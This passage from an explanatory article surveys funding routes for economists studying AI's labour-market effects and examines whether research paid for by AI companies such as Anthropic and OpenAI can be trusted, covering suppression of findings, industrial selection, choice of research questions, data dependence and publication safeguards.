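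PhD students can also take part through a professor's project. *NTU team’s AI tool among 14 projects worldwide funded by OpenAI* (Koh, 2026) describes a team of two professors and two doctoral students at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. They are using spending data from 1.5 million South Koreans to predict how people would respond to policies such as cash handouts. OpenAI funded the team through a call separate from the Exchange, which also has 14 projects.

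Academics who only need the tools may be able to get them free. OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* announced 50,000 new grants of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of its chatbot, with applications opening on 23 November. Each grant covers a researcher and up to two collaborators. OpenAI is awarding them first come, first served, so this round may already have run out. The company plans to reach 200,000 researchers in all.

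### Funders outside the AI companies

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a US research and grantmaking organization, has a call for early-career scholars. Its *Request for Proposals* was open for applications in late November. The subject is how inequality affects economic growth, so a proposal about AI would need to address who gains, who loses, and how that in turn affects growth. A study of productivity alone probably wouldn't fit.

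The organization has previously funded work that was more directly about AI. Equitable Growth's *Request for proposals* (2024) covered competition and workers in a period of AI innovation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Jason Furman were on its advisory committee. Researchers at US colleges and universities could apply, including PhD students at the dissertation stage. The rules may differ this time, so students should check them and the deadline before writing.

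Private foundations can also fund mid-sized projects that Anthropic's programs don't cover. A $400,000 project is far too big for a Research Award, even if the awards came back, and far too small for the Research Fund. The Sloan Foundation (2026) gave Harvard $391,680 for Kyle Myers to study how to allocate scientific resources and credit as researchers use more AI, drawing on fields such as market design and contract theory. His grant went to a university too, but it didn't require a large trial.

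Economists who run field experiments should also look at J-PAL, a research network based at MIT that specializes in randomized trials of anti-poverty policies. It recently added the *PAIE Scholars Program*. Anyone who wants to avoid money from AI companies should ask J-PAL who pays for the program, because a research network may be passing on a donor's funds.

The table matches four kinds of applicant to these routes as they stand in early December 2026.

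| Applicant | Open now | Closed, but worth watching |
|---|---|---|
| PhD student | Public data; Anthropic fellowship, most likely for a cohort after January | A second OpenAI Exchange, as a research assistant; OpenAI's Visiting Researchers |
| Junior professor | Equitable Growth's early-career call, if the subject fits; a Research Fund project led by a larger team | A second OpenAI Exchange, as lead researcher |
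| Policy analyst | Anthropic fellowship, with Python and the right to work; the Research Fund through a policy research organization | Further Anthropic symposia, if the company holds any |
| Field-experiment team | The Research Fund, through a university or an experienced nonprofit | Any Research Fund partner that takes on smaller pilots |

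## Can economic research paid for by an AI company be trusted?

Anthropic has announced no grants from the Research Fund, so nobody can yet judge the studies it pays for. The history of other industries suggests that a body of research can be wrong overall even when each study is honest. A company can tilt the research by holding back its own findings, by backing researchers whose methods happen to suit it, by choosing the questions, or by giving researchers a reason not to offend it. Rules on publication and disclosure help with some of this, but Anthropic and OpenAI promise few such rules when they invite proposals.

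### Findings that a company keeps to itself

Among AI companies, OpenAI has faced the most detailed accusation. In December 2025, Wired's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, had left in September. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

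OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope, and that the team studies AI's wider effects on society as well as its benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that he didn't want to avoid hard subjects, but that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes" and to "build the solutions" (Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes the message). This doesn't really contradict Cunningham, because if economists need a solution before they can publish a problem, publication of the worst problems will be delayed the longest.

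The dispute also had a precedent. When the policy researcher Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, the company moved the economists on his team under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage wasn't the first person at OpenAI to run into trouble over publishing. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had earlier berated Helen Toner, a board member, for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticized the company.

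This kind of influence is the hardest to measure because outsiders can't count papers that never appeared. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies routinely collect data on their users. This makes them more likely than most firms to notice harm, but nondisclosure agreements stop their researchers from talking about it. The paper cites four Meta employees who gave Congress documents that they said showed the company hiding research on risks to children. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

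Anthropic answers that it publishes bad news too. Jack Clark told the Odd Lots podcast in June 2026 that the technology industry had typically told only optimistic stories about its products, and that AI "won't be a wholly optimistic story" (The Transcript Desk, in *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). Anthropic's answer has some support. The company has reported that junior roles make up a shrinking share of its technical vacancies, and its head of economics has publicly contradicted its chief executive on unemployment.

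However, evidence that AI is replacing people is partly good news for a company that sells AI, because it also shows that the product works. A finding that Claude made experienced staff worse at their jobs, or that customers regretted layoffs they had made because of it, would be a better test of Anthropic's openness. Clark himself said in the same interview that disclosure should eventually "be required by law", which would make the public less reliant on the company's goodwill.

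### Honest researchers with convenient methods

Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher of science at the University of California, Irvine, has studied industry's influence on research for years. In a September 2026 essay, she asked what the "funding-starved social sciences" would lose by accepting Anthropic's $200 million (O'Connor (2026), in *The Risks of Taking that Sweet AI Money*). Of the mechanisms in her academic work, industrial selection best fits a grant program.

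*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) takes the term "industrial selection" from Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner. A company finds methods scientists already use that tend to produce results it likes, then funds the people who use them. Those researchers, who don't have to cheat or even use a bad method, then publish more, run larger studies and train more students.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose economists study AI's effect on workers in two ways. Ten studies follow people's pay for five years, and 60% of them find harm. Another ten observe firms for three months after they adopt AI, and 20% of those find harm. The share of all studies that report harm is:

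(6 + 2) / 20 = 40%

Now a company pays for ten more of the short studies, which find harm at the same rate as before:

(6 + 4) / 30 = 33%

Nobody falsified anything and nothing changed for workers, yet someone counting papers would think the evidence of harm had weakened. With a hundred short studies instead of twenty, the share of studies finding harm would drop to 24%. A careful reviewer could correct for this by grouping the studies by design, since the two rates are still 60% and 20%. That gets harder if the funding also determines which researchers become professors and editors, because they may come to treat the short design as normal.

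According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies similarly funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those researchers became prominent because of the funding. They also cite evidence that research funded by drug and device makers routinely reports higher effectiveness, and that reviewers with soda-industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. These comparisons can't show whether funders choose researchers whose methods favor them or pressure researchers directly, but the results favor the funder in either case.

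The Research Fund's preference for randomized trials could make displacement seem easier to manage than it is. If a trial retrains 500 people in a city and most of them find work, the program looks like a success, even if they took jobs that other people would otherwise have had. But Anthropic's proposed statewide "fire drill" is large enough to show whether this is happening, and the company also accepts pilots and program evaluations. There is no good evidence so far that it favors methods that suit its interests, and the first real test will be the list of grantees, which is not out yet.

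### Who chooses the questions

Even a funder that doesn't interfere with researchers' methods decides which research to pay for. In September 2026, Alison Gopnik, James Evans and the political scientist Henry Farrell argued in the *New York Times* that the AI companies are "more interested in smoothing the A.I. transition than questioning it". In *How should social science think about AI?* (2026), Farrell accepts that some people in the companies are public-spirited, but he suspects that senior people there know how unpopular AI is and want help making it easier to accept. According to Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026), the economist Stephen Kinsella has a related worry that people with AI fortunes may found whole institutions that influence which questions economists ask.

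The Research Fund's agenda mostly fits Farrell's description. Nearly all its examples take AI-driven disruption as given and focus on how to help people through it. None would test whether workers would be better off if AI spread more slowly. This gap is odd because Anthropic's own Economic Policy Framework would support government rules to slow displacement if unemployment were high. If governments may need such rules, somebody should find out beforehand which ones work.

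Parts of the agenda come close. Anthropic wants evaluations of tax credits for firms that keep their staff, and evidence on how different taxes on AI would affect its adoption. A team could also propose a study outside the list, such as asking a hospital group to introduce AI quickly at randomly chosen sites and gradually at the others, then comparing what happens to the staff. Anthropic's decision on whether to fund that study would be better evidence of its neutrality than the wording of the agenda.

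Research on social media offers some evidence that having industry ties is associated with choice of topic. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation, which draws attention to users rather than the product, and sparse in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves.

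The study doesn't prove that company money caused the difference. Researchers interested in users may simply have had more reason to work with the companies.

A pessimistic research agenda can also leave things out. Pamela Mishkin, the former OpenAI research leader, told Tiku that AI companies sometimes concentrate on a future in which all workers are automated, and then look less closely at how AI might make existing jobs worse or give employers permission to restructure. An economist who wanted to study the quality of call-center work this year could attract less interest than one proposing a basic income for 2035.

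### Hopes of a job, and of more data

Companies can influence researchers who have never taken their money. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had in mind a possible "future in which they work for Anthropic". He thinks this alone can narrow what people study and recommend. Casper announced in May that he would never work for a Big Tech company. He said the idea came from a friend on Capitol Hill, who claimed that lawmakers prefer to hear from experts with some tie to industry.

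Critics also worry about what happens to academics once the companies hire them, as Anthropic and Google did with three prominent economists in 2026. Brad Carson, a former university president, said Exxon wouldn't let an employee write freely about climate change and that AI companies are no different. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers wouldn't let them publish. He didn't name the firms, so nobody can check the claim. But he chairs a political fundraising group that Anthropic backs, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate.

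Molly Kinder, who runs a new organization on AI and work, is more hopeful. She expects the three economists to press their employers to release more data, and says Anthropic has been open with its own. But she worries that the public loses something if the economists can no longer speak freely, because few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust.

There is little evidence that researchers outside the companies are being cautious. Casper is describing the people around him, and nobody seems to have measured how many economists drop a question because they might want a job later. But the incentive is clear, particularly for fellows who hope to stay on at the company.

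Dependence on data creates a similar incentive. Researchers who joined Social Science One, a data-sharing program with Meta, waited almost two years for the data. They had already produced several papers when the data turned out to be missing nearly half of the users whose political preferences Meta had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that this was deliberate, but the researchers had no independent way to check the data.

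An economist using OpenAI's data under a nondisclosure agreement is in much the same position, and has a reason to stay on good terms with the company if the next paper needs more data. The Economic Index is better because its files are public, so an economist can publish an unwelcome result without losing access, although Anthropic still decides what the files contain.

### Why economists might take the money anyway

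Researchers who turn down a company's grant may not find independent funding to replace it. According to Farrell, the Trump administration is eliminating National Science Foundation (NSF) funding for economics, political science and sociology. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, puts the NSF's spending on social science this year at $95 million. Anthropic's $200 million is more than twice that, though the company will presumably spend it over several years. Without Anthropic's money, a large income-support trial may not happen.

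Answering some questions also requires information that only the companies have, even if usage data are incomplete. O'Connor and her co-authors don't want a complete separation between universities and industry, because collaboration gives researchers access to data they couldn't otherwise get.

Anthropic has also been willing to discuss policies that would cost it money, including a tax on tokens. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* that Dario Amodei, in the essay accompanying the pledge, suggested funding a universal basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Discussing a tax carries little risk while no government is about to pass it. Still, in the Research Fund's agenda, Anthropic asks economists to study who should tax it and how, which a company that wanted only flattering research would be unlikely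 to do.

### How much company ties cost a paper

Even an economist who is sure of staying independent has to earn readers' trust. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized survey of economists and a representative sample of the US public. When respondents learned that an author had a financial, professional or ideological stake in the subject, their trust in the findings fell by 28% on average. Barrios and colleagues estimated from this that readers value a paper with a conflict of interest at 61% of one without. That 39% discount is larger than the fall in trust, probably because readers already trust a paper a little less when they don't know who paid for it.

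Trust in a paper depends heavily on the type of tie to the company. Using a company's private data lowered trust by one-fifth, according to Yale Insights' *The Price of Trust*. When the company that supplied the data also had the right to review the results, trust fell by about half. When the paper made clear that the company had waived that right, trust rose by 12% (Chicago Booth's *Conflicts of Interest Erode Trust in Research*).

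These figures measure a paper's reputation, not its accuracy, so a paper that readers discount may still be sound. The figures may also be inflated, because the same people responded under more than one condition and could have guessed what the researchers expected. In January 2026 the team announced a further experiment that compares separate groups of people, according to the study's registration, *Norms and Practices in the Disclosure of Conflicts of Interest*. Still, the measured effect of review rights is large, and it is directly relevant to the terms that AI companies offer.

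### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The table compares Anthropic's research agenda for the Research Fund with OpenAI's call for its Economic Research Exchange.

| Safeguard | Anthropic's Research Fund | OpenAI's Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Independence in design and analysis | No explicit promise | Yes |
| Freedom to publish without company review | No explicit promise; wants grantees to share findings publicly at milestones | No; publication goes through an OpenAI "review path" |
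| Preregistration | No mention | No mention; suggests a "design lock" as a milestone |
| Disclosure of the funding in papers | No mention | No mention |
| Outside body to choose the projects | No mention | No mention |

OpenAI says it will coordinate publication to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are normal when a company shares sensitive data, but "appropriate context" is vague enough to cover a request to soften a conclusion. The call neither gives OpenAI an explicit veto nor rules one out. A project needs to produce only one written output, which can be a memo, so a researcher could meet the terms without publishing anything. OpenAI describes the terms as preliminary, and a signed agreement could improve on them.

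Anthropic's request for early public results is better protection against burying a study, because suppressing a trial is awkward once the first findings are out. Anthropic also listed no right of review among the terms of the old Research Awards, but that doesn't mean it waived the right. An applicant to the Research Fund should look for an explicit waiver in the request for proposals and get it into the grant agreement.

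**Preregistration** means publishing a dated plan of a study's hypotheses and analysis before seeing the results. It would suit the Research Fund well because a trial with several public milestones lets everyone choose which numbers to emphasize, and a plan fixes in advance which ones count.

Company-funded research has limits, as Meta's study of the 2020 US election with academic researchers showed. One of its papers disclosed three dozen departures from the research plan. It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the study, which reduced the content the researchers were measuring. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters in factories only while someone measures the pollution. A trial of Claude in workplaces could have the same problem if Anthropic changed the model partway through, so the researchers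 would need to record which version people used.

A company that follows a plan for one study can still use different standards in the next. Meta's researchers had accepted a lenient statistical threshold, p < 0.1, in earlier work on Facebook's benefits to wellbeing. The election study found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a p-value of 0.015. After a stricter correction for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value was 0.076, which no longer counted as significant but would have under the earlier threshold.

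Disclosure rules in economics are weak. The legal writer Kate Conlow argues that the weak requirements for American academic economists damage both research and policy, according to ProMarket. Authors in other fields often ignore the rules they have. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent industry ties in 42% of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests. A public list of grantees would let readers check such declarations.

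Disclosure also does little to counter industrial selection. Even if all 30 papers in the invented example named their funders on the first page, the share finding harm would still be 33%.

**Money through a third party.** Casper, who won't work for Big Tech, said he would consider money from AI companies if it reached him through someone else. This can work if the intermediary really makes the decisions, but Bak-Coleman describes a worrying case. The Laude Institute, which a technology investor launched, runs the Moonshots program with about $44 million, including $17.25 million from the NSF. Its selection committee included senior figures from Google and Microsoft. By his count, thirteen of the academics on the committee could plausibly have applied for the grants, and eight of them were on teams that received funding.

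This doesn't show that anyone judged their own proposal, and some of the winners are leaders in their fields. But one of the program's topics, retraining workers, is also a priority for Anthropic, so the intermediary's questions were still close to the industry's own. Economists applying to any future partner that runs small pilots for Anthropic should ask whether it can choose its own topics and reject the company's suggestions.
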